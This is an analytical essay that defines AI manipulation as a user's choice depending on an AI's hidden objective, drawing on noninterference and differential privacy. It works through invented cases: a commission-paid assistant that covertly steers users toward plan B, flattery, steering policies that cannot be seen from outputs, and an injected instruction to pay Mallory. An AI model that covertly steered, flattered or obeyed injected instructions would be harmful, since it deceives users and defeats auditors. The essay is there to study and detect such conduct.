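# Defining AI manipulation as bounded influence across counterfactual executions

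## What manipulation means, and what it is to compare two executions

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system on a person's beliefs or choices through illegitimate means. Philosophers and AI developers disagree about which means are illegitimate, and their definitions mostly use words such as "covert" or "bypass", which testers need considerable judgement to apply to a transcript. Computer security researchers have a more exact way to define secrecy. Since the early 1980s, they have compared two runs of a system that differ in one hidden input and asked whether an observer could tell the runs apart. Manipulation could be defined similarly, by comparing the conversation a person had with an AI to the one they would have had if the AI had pursued a different goal.

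In an invented example, an assistant advises users who must choose between two plans, A and B. Each plan is better with probability 1/2, and the assistant knows which one is. A neutral assistant recommends the better plan. An assistant that secretly earns commission on B recommends B whenever B is better, and when A is better it still recommends B half the time, as if it had tossed a private coin. The user believes the assistant is neutral and follows its advice.

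Here q is the relevant fact (which plan is better), M is the assistant's messages, and C is the user's final choice. The hidden objective, θ, is the aim of the assistant's behaviour when the user does not know that aim. In this example, θ is either "neutral" or "commission". An execution is one complete run of the interaction, consisting of the facts, the messages, and the user's final beliefs and choice. When B is the better plan, the neutral and commission-driven assistants both recommend B, and the user rightly chooses it. The main accounts already disagree about whether manipulation has occurred in this case.

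### What philosophers count as manipulation

The philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote this definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They are concerned with manipulation that AI systems learn without their designers wanting it, and they also think covertness is probably necessary. They call the influence persuasion if the person knows of it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows of it but does not accept it. The adviser fits this account well, because the user doesn't know that a commission exists.

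A lot of manipulation is done openly, though. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a mother who reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her, to get her to change a trivial decision that is none of the mother's business. The daughter sees what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. In another case, a couple disagree about a camping trip, and one of them settles the disagreement by asking the children, in front of the other, who wants to go.

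Radim Bělohrad, who holds that all manipulation deceives, answers such cases by arguing that the manipulator could not openly declare the aim and still succeed, and that influence that works on someone who sees through it is really coercion. Cohen replies to the first point with open-label placebos, which appear to work even though doctors tell patients that they are placebos. He replies to the second with the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. Their visits raise prescriptions even though the doctors know exactly why they have come, and it would be odd to call their charm coercion. Cohen's cases are hard to explain away, and they matter for any definition built on a hidden objective, since the daughter knows her mother's objective.

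Another account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Robert Noggle, whose survey Carroll and colleagues draw on, lists it alongside two others, manipulation as trickery and manipulation as pressure. The bypassing account covers guilt and flattery, which an account based on secrecy misses, but its boundaries are unclear. Graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving work on the emotions and may tell the viewer nothing new, yet few people would call them manipulative without hesitation. Manipulation can also work through reason, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane talks about real recent crashes, and the friend reasons from true statements to the conclusion the speaker wanted. The adviser's user also reasons soundly, since it is sensible to take advice from an informed and neutral source, but starts from a false premise, so the trickery account suits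 this case better.

On the indifference view in Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), manipulation is influence aimed at some goal where the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain the choice of means. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician wins votes with good arguments but uses them only because she has worked out that they win votes. Klenk counts this as manipulation, even though a transcript of her speeches would show nothing wrong. The view does not require a scheming mind, because Klenk refers to functions where others refer to intentions. A video recommender whose function is to hold attention therefore manipulates, since nothing in its choice of the next video depends on whether the viewer has a reason to watch it.

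The indifference view arguably implies that the assistant on commission manipulates even when B is better and its advice is right, because the commission alone would have produced the same advice. To apply his criterion in practice, Klenk suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. This compares an actual execution with a counterfactual one, though he leaves it as an initial idea. He also concedes that the view might count too much of what generative AI does as manipulation.

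### The four axes

Carroll and colleagues group the elements of these accounts into four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and do not settle on any one account.

An incentive exists when some behaviour would raise the reward that a system receives in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for engagement has an incentive to make its users more predictable. Incentives are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A poorly trained system may never act on its incentive, and a randomly initialised one could by chance behave as manipulatively as possible. In their usage, a system has intent when an observer can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. This definition makes no claim about machine minds. One test they discuss is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected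 the world differently, which is again a question about counterfactual executions. Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation also has a drawback, because a system that tries actions at random while it learns would then count as a manipulator after a single accidental success.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking people, because they may be mistaken about how a system works, and raising the possibility of covert influence can incline them to report it. The designers of a black-box model may not understand its strategies either.

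Harm is the axis that most explicitly involves a counterfactual. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and co-authors on which an action harms a person if that person would, on balance, have been better off without it. This definition needs a baseline, the counterfactual execution against which influence is measured, and no baseline is neutral. People change without any AI, often for the better, and "without the recommender" might mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. On that view, a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster manipulates them, which is absurd because the program is meant to change what they know.

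The example of the adviser on commission clearly involves incentive and covertness. It doesn't specify how the assistant came to behave as it does, so we can't tell whether there is intent. Harm occurs only in executions where A was better and the user took B.

### What two AI companies now write

The developers' definitions draw on the same ideas. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, manipulation means trying to influence someone "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The smoking warning is therefore not manipulation under this definition. Anthropic also offers a heuristic about secrecy, which treats it as a red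 flag if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. Anthropic defines deception separately, as trying to create false beliefs that the person has not consented to and would not consent to. By that standard the adviser on commission deceives, whether or not it also manipulates.

Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation centres on harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) defines it as "exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into making harmful choices", and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in line with their own interests. An appeal to guilt that got someone to see a doctor would fit neither category.

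Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks, includes a capability threshold, labeled exploratory, for models able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The additional harm is relative to a baseline without generative AI. The threshold concerns how much a model can influence people and how much harm results, so a model could reach it with arguments that Anthropic would call legitimate.

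All these definitions require a judge to classify an act of influence. None specifies which two executions to compare, or what has to stay the same between them.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this specification to computer security in 1982, under the name noninterference, as part of work at SRI, a research institute in California. They wanted a simple way to state a security policy separately from the machine that has to satisfy it. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with its commands affects what the second group can see.

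Lecture slides from Purdue University give a test for this. The test runs a sequence of commands, then runs it again without the commands that group G issued. G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every sequence, the users in G′ observe the same thing in both runs. For a program with one secret input and one public input, the property is that out(x, s) = out(x, s′) for every public input x and every pair of secrets s and s′.

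This program satisfies it:

```
t = secret + 1
out = 2 * public
```

The program reads the secret and even calculates with it, but with the public input at 3 the output is 6 for every possible secret. The next program violates the property:

```
out = 0
if secret > 100: out = 1
```

The program never copies the secret, so an auditor who searched the code for a line that does would find none. But a secret of 50 gives 0 and a secret of 200 gives 1, so anyone who sees the output learns which side of 100 the secret is on. Noninterference catches this leak because it concerns only what the output depends on. That is a large part of its appeal for AI systems, whose inner workings nobody can read line by line.

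### Why a single execution settles nothing

The last program outputs 1 when the secret is 200. So does a program that always outputs 1, which leaks nothing. We therefore can't tell the two programs apart from that one execution.

Clarkson and Schneider named properties of this kind in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A trace property is a set of executions, and a system satisfies it if all the system's executions belong to the set. "The program never divides by zero" is a trace property because an inspector can check each execution separately, and one bad execution proves a violation. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of executions, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's executions is one of those sets.

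The adviser example shows why noninterference cannot be a trace property, which is defined by a list of permitted executions. Suppose plan A is always the better one. An assistant that recommends A whatever its objective satisfies noninterference, so the list must include "neutral, recommends A" and "commission, recommends A". An assistant that recommends B whatever its objective also satisfies it, even though the advice is bad, so the list must include "neutral, recommends B" and "commission, recommends B" as well. The list now contains all four possible executions, so every assistant passes, including the one it was meant to exclude, which recommends A when neutral and B when on commission.

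An auditor cannot find a violation from logs alone, because logs contain only executions under the objective the assistant actually had. The auditor must also be able to produce the other execution, with the objective changed, or have a model of the assistant good enough to predict it.

Random behaviour makes it harder to compare two executions. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, model conference peer-review software and ask whether a reviewer could learn anything about papers he does not review. The system satisfies noninterference if the editor always adopts the most favourable verdict on a paper, at least in the small cases that their tool checked, with up to three reviewers and three papers, but violates it if the editor picks freely among the verdicts. Given one "accept" and one "major revision", the editor may choose differently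 in two executions that look the same to the reviewer up to that point, so the property fails even though no secret affected the choice.

A weaker property, generalized noninterference, allows this. It requires that for any two executions there exist a third that combines what the reviewer sees in one with the secrets of the other. The editor who picks freely satisfies it. The property fails when Macedo and Pacheco let the decision depend on the verdicts on all the other papers, as it might if the editor had a quota to fill.

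But generalized noninterference considers only what is possible, not how probable it is. Suppose A is better than B. A neutral adviser usually recommends A but occasionally recommends B by mistake, while an adviser on commission recommends B 99 times in 100. Both recommendations are possible under both objectives, so the property holds even though the commission largely determines the advice. A definition that covers advisers whose recommendations are random therefore has to compare probabilities.

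### From secrecy to integrity

Secrecy concerns what leaks out of a system, and integrity concerns what an untrusted source can alter in it. The same mathematics describes both. For example, the secret in the threshold program could be relabeled as text from an unknown website, and the output as the account that receives a payment. The dependence that was a leak would then let a stranger redirect the money.

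Manipulation resembles a failure of integrity, the security property that an untrusted source should not affect a protected output. Here the hidden objective θ is the untrusted source and the person's belief or choice C is the protected output, so changing θ should not change C. None of the philosophers or companies above defines manipulation this way. This definition applies that published property to their question.

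The fit is imperfect in two ways that affect what is built on it. First, a program that handles payments should ignore the stranger's text entirely, but the user consulted the assistant in order to be influenced by it, so the fact q should influence the user and θ should not. Second, the user wants θ disclosed rather than kept secret. An assistant that announces its commission leaks its objective completely, which gives the user a chance to discount the advice.

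### Changing one input and measuring the difference

"Changing θ" here means intervening on it, in the sense used in the theory of causation. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets everything downstream run as it normally would. Suppose a camera shows a coin on a screen. Someone who only watches sees that the coin and the screen always agree, but can't tell which one influences the other. Interventions show that the coin influences the screen and not the reverse, because turning the coin over changes the screen, while painting "tails" on the screen doesn't move the coin.

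Observation could mislead in the same way for the adviser. If companies put assistants on commission mainly in regions where B is usually the better plan, those assistants would recommend B more often even if the commission had no effect on them. An intervention on θ changes the objective and leaves q alone. If we also hold the assistant's private coin toss fixed, we get a counterfactual execution, which is the run that would have occurred if one chosen input had been different and the rest the same. A tester who can't access the toss can compare the two probability distributions over many runs.

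Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5. If a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.8, the distance between them is 0.3. Two fair coins are at distance 0, and a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin are at distance 1. The distance also determines how well someone can guess which coin was tossed. If someone picks the fair or the bent coin with equal probability, tosses it once and shows the result, the best strategy is to guess "bent" on heads and "fair" on tails. This is right with probability (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a blind guess.

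Mutual information counts in bits how much one variable reveals about another on average. For X and Y with joint probabilities p(x, y) it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and truthfully reports the result, the report carries 1 bit of information about the toss. If the friend ignores the coin and says "heads" or "tails" at random, the report carries none. If the friend reports correctly nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning the report carries as much information about the toss as the toss does about the report, so it cannot show on its own which one influences the other.

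The two measures can give very different impressions of the same situation. In the guessing game, a single toss carries only about 0.07 bits about which coin it was, although the bent coin makes heads 30 percentage points more likely. If the bent coin is selected only once in a thousand games, the distance between the coins is still 0.3, but the information in a toss drops below 0.0003 bits, because an observer who always assumes the fair coin is hardly ever wrong. The same is true of rare hidden objectives. If one assistant in a thousand works on commission, an assistant's recommendation gives an observer almost no information about θ on average, but the low average does not make the user who gets the commissioned assistant any better off.

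## Independence from the AI's hidden objective

If a person would have made the same choice whatever the AI was secretly trying to achieve, then the hidden objective did not influence that choice. The relational definition of manipulation therefore compares executions that differ only in the hidden objective θ, with the same facts and the same person, and counts any resulting difference in the person's choice C as manipulation. Approximate versions allow a difference up to some bound.

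Nobody appears to have published the definition in this form. The closest published version is an informal one in *Optimisation in manipulating humans: engineered fanatics vs yes-men*, an online essay about AI systems that learn what humans want and then pursue it. The essay calls a learning process "honest" if the final human values don't depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. Suppose an AI earns a score for pursuing whichever goal the human ends up endorsing. It will prefer the human to endorse a goal that makes high scores easy to get. Rescaling the scores makes a different goal the easy one, and if that changes which goal the human endorses, the process is manipulable.

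*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition includes the elements needed here, but it doesn't compare one execution with another. The relational definition below therefore combines published ideas. It takes the comparison from noninterference and the bounds from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them.

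### Exact and approximate forms

Let P_θ(E | q, h) be the probability that the choice of person h falls in the set E, when the relevant fact is q and someone has set the AI's objective to θ. The exact form requires that

P_θ(E | q, h) = P_θ′(E | q, h)

for every pair of objectives θ and θ′, every fact q, every person h and every E. An auditor varies the objective, by intervention. The auditor holds fixed the fact, the person (including what they believe and want when the conversation starts) and the rest of the AI system. The comparison is between the two probability distributions of the person's choice.

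The messages M must be free to vary because the objective influences the person through them. If we held them fixed as well, the definition would be empty, since someone who reads the same transcript reacts the same way whatever objective lay behind it. Security researchers sometimes hold the transcript fixed. *PerMIT* (2026), a design that protects the long-term memory of AI agents against planted content, rules out additional hidden influence once the complete transcript shown to the user is fixed, but acknowledges that the displayed text can steer what the user types next. That limit is sensible for a memory system, but manipulation happens mostly through the displayed text.

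Few real systems would pass the exact form, as any trace of dependence violates it. The total-variation form allows a distance of up to δ:

TV(P_θ(C | q, h), P_θ′(C | q, h)) ≤ δ

If δ is 0.01, then among a thousand people like h, at most ten more will make any given choice under one objective than under the other. The likelihood-ratio form instead limits how many times more probable one objective can make any outcome:

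P_θ(E | q, h) ≤ e^ε · P_θ′(E | q, h)

An ε of 0 gives the exact form, 0.05 allows a ratio of about 1.05, and ln 2 (about 0.69) allows a ratio of 2. The bound also means that someone who knows the fact and otherwise sees only the person's choice can't change their odds between two objectives by more than a factor of e^ε.

Differential privacy uses the same ratio. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes a standard that compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one user's data while everyone else's participation is held fixed. The distributions of the published output must be within a factor e^ε of each other, plus an allowance δ. Setting ε to 0 in this bound gives the total-variation form, and setting δ to 0 gives the likelihood-ratio form. The guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbours, and it is weaker if they may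 differ only in a single action by a user. The relational definition similarly depends on which objectives are compared. A test that covers only "neutral" and "commission on B" gives a weaker guarantee than one that covers a commission on every product the company sells.

*Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) applies the ratio to persuasion, but to a different variable. A sender chooses signals to influence a receiver, and the bound limits how much the signals may reveal about private parts of the state of the world. In the terms used here, this restricts dependence on q, which would make an adviser less informative. The relational definition instead restricts dependence on θ and leaves the adviser free to report q.

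The total-variation form can permit rare but serious harm. At δ = 0.01, a system passes even if its hidden objective leads one extra user in a thousand to hand over their savings. The likelihood-ratio form would rule this out if the outcome were otherwise rare, but it can also reject a system over a negligible difference in probability. An outcome that is impossible under one objective and has a one-in-a-million chance under the other violates it at every ε.

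### The adviser, with and without the facts

In the adviser example, the commission changes the advice only when A is better, and then only half the time.

| Fact | Users who choose B, neutral | Users who choose B, commission | Distance | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not held fixed | 50% | 75% | 0.25 | ln 2 |
| A is better | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | unbounded |
| B is better | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

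In the first row, the change in the share of users who choose A determines ε. That share falls from 50% to 25%, a ratio of 2, while the share who choose B rises by a ratio of only 1.5, and ε has to cover the larger ratio. When A is better, no finite ε is enough, because a neutral adviser never sends the user to B and no multiple of zero reaches 50%. In that case, a single recommendation of B proves that the adviser isn't neutral.

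The definition uses the rows with the fact held fixed and takes the worst result among them, because averaging over the facts can hide the influence. If A were the better plan in only one case in a hundred, the distance in the first row would shrink to 0.005, which passes almost any threshold, although a user who needed A would still have only a 50% chance of choosing it. The ratio wouldn't shrink, since the share choosing A would fall from 1% to 0.5%, so ε would still be ln 2. If each plan is better for half the users, an assistant whose hidden objective is to always recommend the worse plan leaves half its users with B, exactly as a neutral assistant would. The distance without the fact is then 0 even though every user has the wrong plan, while the distance with the fact held fixed is 1.

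Relative integrity, a security property from Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), shows what goes wrong if q is left free. It compares an AI agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads. The agent has relative integrity if everything it does under an attacker's influence is something the reference could also do given the same trusted inputs, possibly after reading different untrusted content. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The agent can follow a hidden instruction to change the payee to Mallory without violating relative integrity, because the reference would also have paid Mallory if the invoice had named her. Following a hidden instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 in addition to the invoice does violate it, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.

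If the reference could vary q, the adviser on commission would pass in the same way as the changed payee, because a neutral adviser does recommend B in the executions where B is better. We can exclude this case only if q is one of the inputs held fixed on both sides.

The facts held fixed in both executions must also be settled before the conversation begins. If the assistant could use up the last places on plan A and so make B the better choice, holding "A is full" fixed in both executions would hide what the assistant had done.

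### Small pushes over a long conversation

Most conversations with an assistant have many messages, and each may depend slightly on the AI's hidden objective. The ε values of successive steps add up, a rule that *PRINCE* (2013), a paper on privacy in social networks, gives for randomised computations in general. The rule applies to a conversation if each message satisfies its own bound whatever came before it. If each of 40 messages has ε = 0.05, the bound for the whole conversation is 2, which permits a likelihood ratio of up to e², about 7.4. To keep the conversation to ln 2, the first row of the adviser's table, each message would need an ε of about 0.017.

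The figure of 7.4 is a ceiling, and typical effects are much smaller. Suppose each message describes the plans in one of two ways, and the description that favours B appears 51.25% of the time under commission and 48.75% under neutrality. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.05, the most the bound allows for one message. A conversation in which all 40 descriptions favour B is 7.4 times more probable under commission, but it almost never happens. Across all possible conversations, the total variation distance between the two objectives is about 0.125, so the commission can shift the user's final choice by at most 12.5 percentage points, which is still five times the maximum shift from a single message. Over 400 messages, the distance rises to about 0.38.

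A tester would need roughly 6,300 samples of a single message under each objective to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 48.75% and 51.25% at the usual significance level. Testing messages one at a time is therefore likely to miss influence that matters over a month of use.

Total-variation bounds also add up across messages, but they become uninformative sooner. At δ = 0.05 per message, the summed bound reaches 1 after 20 messages, and from then on it guarantees nothing because total-variation distance can never exceed 1.

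### Advice that ought to change minds

People consult an adviser because they want to change their beliefs, so a definition that forbids influence would forbid good advice. The relational definition compares what the user would believe after the conversation under different AI objectives, not what they believed before and after it. A neutral adviser can take someone from complete uncertainty to the right answer, and there is no distance between the outcomes as long as an adviser with another objective would have done the same.

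The objection is harder to answer when the two objectives differ. When A is better, the distance between the neutral adviser and the adviser on commission is 0.5, whichever one the user consulted. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts a system that can be put on commission as manipulative, even in executions where it is neutral. It doesn't identify which of the two objectives is responsible.

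Dongol starts from the same difficulty in security. A useful agent violates classical integrity by design, because it pays the amount stated on an invoice. The remedy is to name one system as the reference. If the reference is the neutral adviser, its distance is 0 and that of the adviser on commission is 0.5. Choosing a reference takes judgement, and people who disagree about manipulation will probably also disagree about the reference. Distances work better here than Dongol's criterion, which requires only that the reference *could* behave the same way. Like generalized noninterference, that criterion ignores how often it does.

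An AI's objective should sometimes affect what the user chooses. Someone who asks an assistant to help them keep to a diet should end up ordering a different dinner from someone who asks for the best meal in town. Each user set the objective and knows what it is, so it isn't hidden. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals and evidence that survives the person's own scrutiny. The relational definition therefore needs different rules for influence from known and hidden objectives.

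### Disclosure as permitted release

Noninterference is also too rigid for ordinary software. A login program has to reveal whether a password was correct, which depends on the secret. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes the two exceptions that programming languages provide: declassification, which deliberately releases secret information, and endorsement, which deliberately lets untrusted information affect trusted data. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by testing whether an attacker can violate a protected condition beyond an allowed amount of leakage.

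For an adviser, the natural declassification is to disclose the commission. The definition then compares only objectives with the same disclosure, so the user's choice may depend on θ only through what the assistant disclosed. An assistant that discloses its commission on B but conceals a bonus for selling the premium version of B would still fail the independence condition.

Disclosure may not change the user's choice. Suppose the user learns exactly how the adviser on commission behaves. It recommends A only when A is better, so the user can trust that advice completely. It recommends B in 75% of cases, and B is better in 50% of all cases, so a recommendation of B is right two times in three. That is better than a guess, so the user's best policy is still to follow the advice, and a quarter of users still end up with the wrong plan. But users now know how far to trust a recommendation of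 B, and can ask someone else. If wrongly choosing B would be more than twice as bad as wrongly choosing A, perhaps because B ties them in for years, they should choose A regardless of the advice.

Full disclosure is a problem for the definition because no other objective shares the disclosure, which leaves nothing to compare. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) describes a property with the same problem, Chong and Myers's noninterference until declassification. It applies the ordinary test up to the permitted release and doesn't constrain the system afterwards. An assistant could satisfy it by announcing its commission in the first message and then making the user feel guilty for hesitating. The mother in Cohen's example would also pass, because her daughter sees exactly what she is doing.

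Many security definitions also assume that an observer remembers everything. A fact disclosed at the start of a conversation then counts as known throughout, even if the user has forgotten it 300 messages later. Askarov and Chong have defined knowledge for observers with weaker memories, and their definition would suit human users better.

Whether disclosure protects people is partly an empirical question. Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics in an assistant's messages and explains which hidden incentive they might serve. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective, some with these disclosures and some without. Those who saw them shifted their beliefs 78% less toward the model's objective. Because the model had a hidden objective in both groups, the experiment measured the effect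 of disclosure. Measuring the effect of the objective requires assigning objectives at random. DISARM also told people far more than a simple commission disclosure would. Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that disclosure alone can backfire, for example by leading people to give biased advice too much weight or to feel pressure to follow advice they distrust.

An early prototype of DISARM included a panel where users could look up how an assistant without the incentive might have responded. The panel thus showed them at least one message of a counterfactual execution. In a pilot, the 12 participants found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, and the designers removed it.

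It also matters who controls the disclosure. Askarov and Myers give the example of a server that must keep new data secret until an embargo ends:

```
if request_time >= embargo_time
 then return declassify(new_data)
 else return old_data
```

The release is deliberate, but the requester supplies `request_time`, so the requester decides whether the embargo has ended. A rule that requires an assistant to disclose its commission "where relevant" has the same flaw if the assistant decides what is relevant.

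Askarov and Myers define an attacker's knowledge as the set of secrets consistent with everything the attacker has seen. Attacker control is the set of attacks that would have affected this knowledge in the same way as the actual attack, so a larger set means less influence. Suppose a program outputs whether u < h, where h is a secret with the value 7 and the attacker chooses u. An attacker who sets u to 5 sees "true" and learns that h is greater than 5. Before the output, attacker control contained every attack that reaches that line of the program. Afterward, it contains only those with u below 7. Because the set shrank, the attacker influenced what the program released, and the program isn't robust in their sense. If the program published h in full before making the comparison, it would be robust, since the attacker would learn the same thing whatever u was.

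By analogy, a disclosure is robust if the hidden objective cannot shape it. A fixed statement of the commission comes close, because the company attaches it to every conversation before the assistant writes anything.

The same idea suggests grading a single execution by counting the objectives that would have led to the same choice. When B is the better plan, both "neutral" and "commission" count. When A is better and the private coin toss sends the user to B, only "commission" counts. Askarov and Myers have a parallel concept, attacker impact, for an attacker's influence on trusted data, which corresponds here to the user's choice. Nobody seems to have applied either concept to human decisions.

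### Opposite pushes on different people

Averaging over people can also hide influence. Suppose that under a neutral objective, 50 of 100 cautious users and 50 of 100 adventurous users choose B. If the assistant instead earns more when cautious users choose B and when adventurous users choose A, it leads 90 cautious users and 10 adventurous users to choose B. In total, 100 of the 200 users choose B under both objectives, so the overall distance is 0, although the distance within each group is 0.4.

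This kind of personalisation would be easy to build. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes a company steering a model's output while it runs, pushing gently on people it expects to resist and harder on those it expects to be receptive. He presents this as technically feasible but does not claim that current products do it.

The definition avoids cancellation because it holds the person h fixed. An experiment can observe each person under only one objective, since nobody can have the same conversation twice without remembering the first, and group figures are consistent with a wide range of effects. If 50% of users choose B under neutrality and 75% under commission, the commission may have changed the choices of anywhere from 25% to 75% of users. At the high end, half of all users would have switched from A to B and a quarter from B to A. The adviser example falls at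 the low end only because we know that the commission never switches anyone from B to A. An experimenter can compare people by age or stated preferences, but opposite effects within each group would stay hidden.

Language models are easier to test than people because a tester can give a model the identical conversation as often as needed and change only the objective. If the distributions of the model's messages are within distance δ of each other, the distributions of the person's choices must be too, because the messages are the only route from the objective to the person. A tester could therefore bound the objective's influence on any person without recruiting participants. This test is strict, since a difference in greeting counts as much as a difference in advice. It's also hard to complete, because any particular feature a tester checks, such as whether the message recommends B, gives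 only a lower bound on the distance between the message distributions.

### Which objective would it otherwise have had?

The adviser's objective can be switched between two settings, but a trained model may have nothing similar. MacDermott, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024) propose a formal definition of the intention behind an AI system's decision, based on the system's reasons for it, but they note that attributing intent to AI is contentious and that no theory of it is generally accepted. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI's planning may not be recognisable as planning to influence anyone, even when it results in influence. If we can't identify a model's objective, it's unclear what it would mean for the model to have a different one.

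One response is to define θ as something an auditor can change. The simplest candidate is the operator's hidden instructions, which a tester can edit without changing the model. Another is a steering policy of the kind Camargo describes, which raises the probability of some words just before the model picks one. Such a policy multiplies the odds of an answer. A model that recommends B half the time will recommend it 75% of the time if the policy triples B's odds. To take B from 1% to 50%, the policy has to multiply the odds by 99. The counterfactual execution is then easy to define as the same conversation with the policy switched off.

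Camargo also proves that no one can tell from outputs alone whether such a policy exists. If the unsteered model's answers follow a distribution P, then for any distribution Q that uses only answers the model could already give, a scoring rule can turn P into Q by raising or lowering each answer's probability according to the logarithm of Q/P. Another company could train a model that produces Q with no steering at all. Users of the two products would see identical behaviour, but switching off the steering would change only the first product, so the relational definition could count that one as manipulative and the other not. To tell them apart, an auditor needs access to the system's internals, a reference copy to run, or cryptographic proof of which software the company is running.

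The comparison is even harder when the objective is part of the training. The natural alternative is a model trained with a different reward, but retraining would also change much else, such as the model's style and mistakes. Even two models trained with the same reward would differ, so a fair test would have to show that models trained for different objectives differ by more than that.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early paper on the risks of language models, is more optimistic because developers often have the agent's objective function and can check whether a person's response benefited the agent. Developers do have the reward used in training, but a system may not end up pursuing what its reward measured. The definition seems most secure where θ is an instruction or a steering policy, and less secure where θ is an aim the model acquired on its own, which is the case that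 worries many AI safety researchers most.

### Flattery that never varies

Suppose an assistant tells every user how perceptive they are before giving any advice, and this makes them more likely to buy. It does so whether it is neutral, on commission for A or on commission for B. Because the flattery doesn't depend on the objective, the relational definition doesn't count it as manipulation.

Dongol accepts the equivalent result in security. An agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice says has relative integrity, because the attacker's content made no difference. Dongol calls this "a bug, not a vulnerability". A stronger property, reachable relative integrity, requires that the reference can reproduce everything the system does, whether or not anyone attacked it. The double payment fails this requirement. A similar fix for flattery would compare the assistant with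 one that doesn't flatter, or with no AI at all.

Another reply is that the set of objectives was too small. Smith and colleagues note that training a model on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable and sycophantic answers. An assistant on commission for A and one on commission for B may flatter equally because both learned to please. If the comparison includes a model trained without that pressure, the flattery does depend on the objective. The outcome of the test therefore depends on who chooses the objectives, and a company that wanted to pass could leave out any that would make it fail.

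For Klenk, flattery that serves a sale is manipulation even if it never varies, because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the assistant uses it. *Alignment of Language Agents* reaches a similar conclusion without requiring intent. Under its definition, a language agent manipulates a person if the person's response benefits the agent and came about because the agent bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. The paper acknowledges that this may be too broad, since it also covers images that show the dangers of smoking.

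## Comparison with what the human would have concluded without the AI

A comparison with no assistant at all would detect the unvarying flattery that the relational definition misses, because users would have bought less without the assistant. Definitions of this kind use one counterfactual execution as the baseline and measure how far the AI moves the person from it.

Distance from a baseline is a poor test of manipulation on its own. Suppose the users in the adviser example would guess between the two plans if they had no assistant.

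| Better plan | Choose B with no assistant | Choose B with neutral adviser | Choose B with adviser on commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The neutral adviser moves users 0.5 away from where guessing would have left them, whether A or B is better. The adviser on commission moves them by 0.5 when B is better and not at all when A is better. A limit below 0.5 on distance from this baseline would therefore rule out the neutral adviser in both cases and the adviser on commission in only one. To avoid this, a definition has to count only some kinds of change, or use a better baseline than what users would conclude without the AI.

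### Doing nothing as the baseline

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts only changes to a person's values and losses of their power. He proposed his measure in 2024 as part of an attempt to define corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. It compares the AI's policy π, a rule for what the AI does in every situation, with the null policy π₀, under which the AI does nothing:

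manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

V is the person's values, and P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the values they might hold under policy π. The function sim measures how similar two distributions are, from 0 if they don't overlap to 1 if they are identical. For sim, Harms suggests exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

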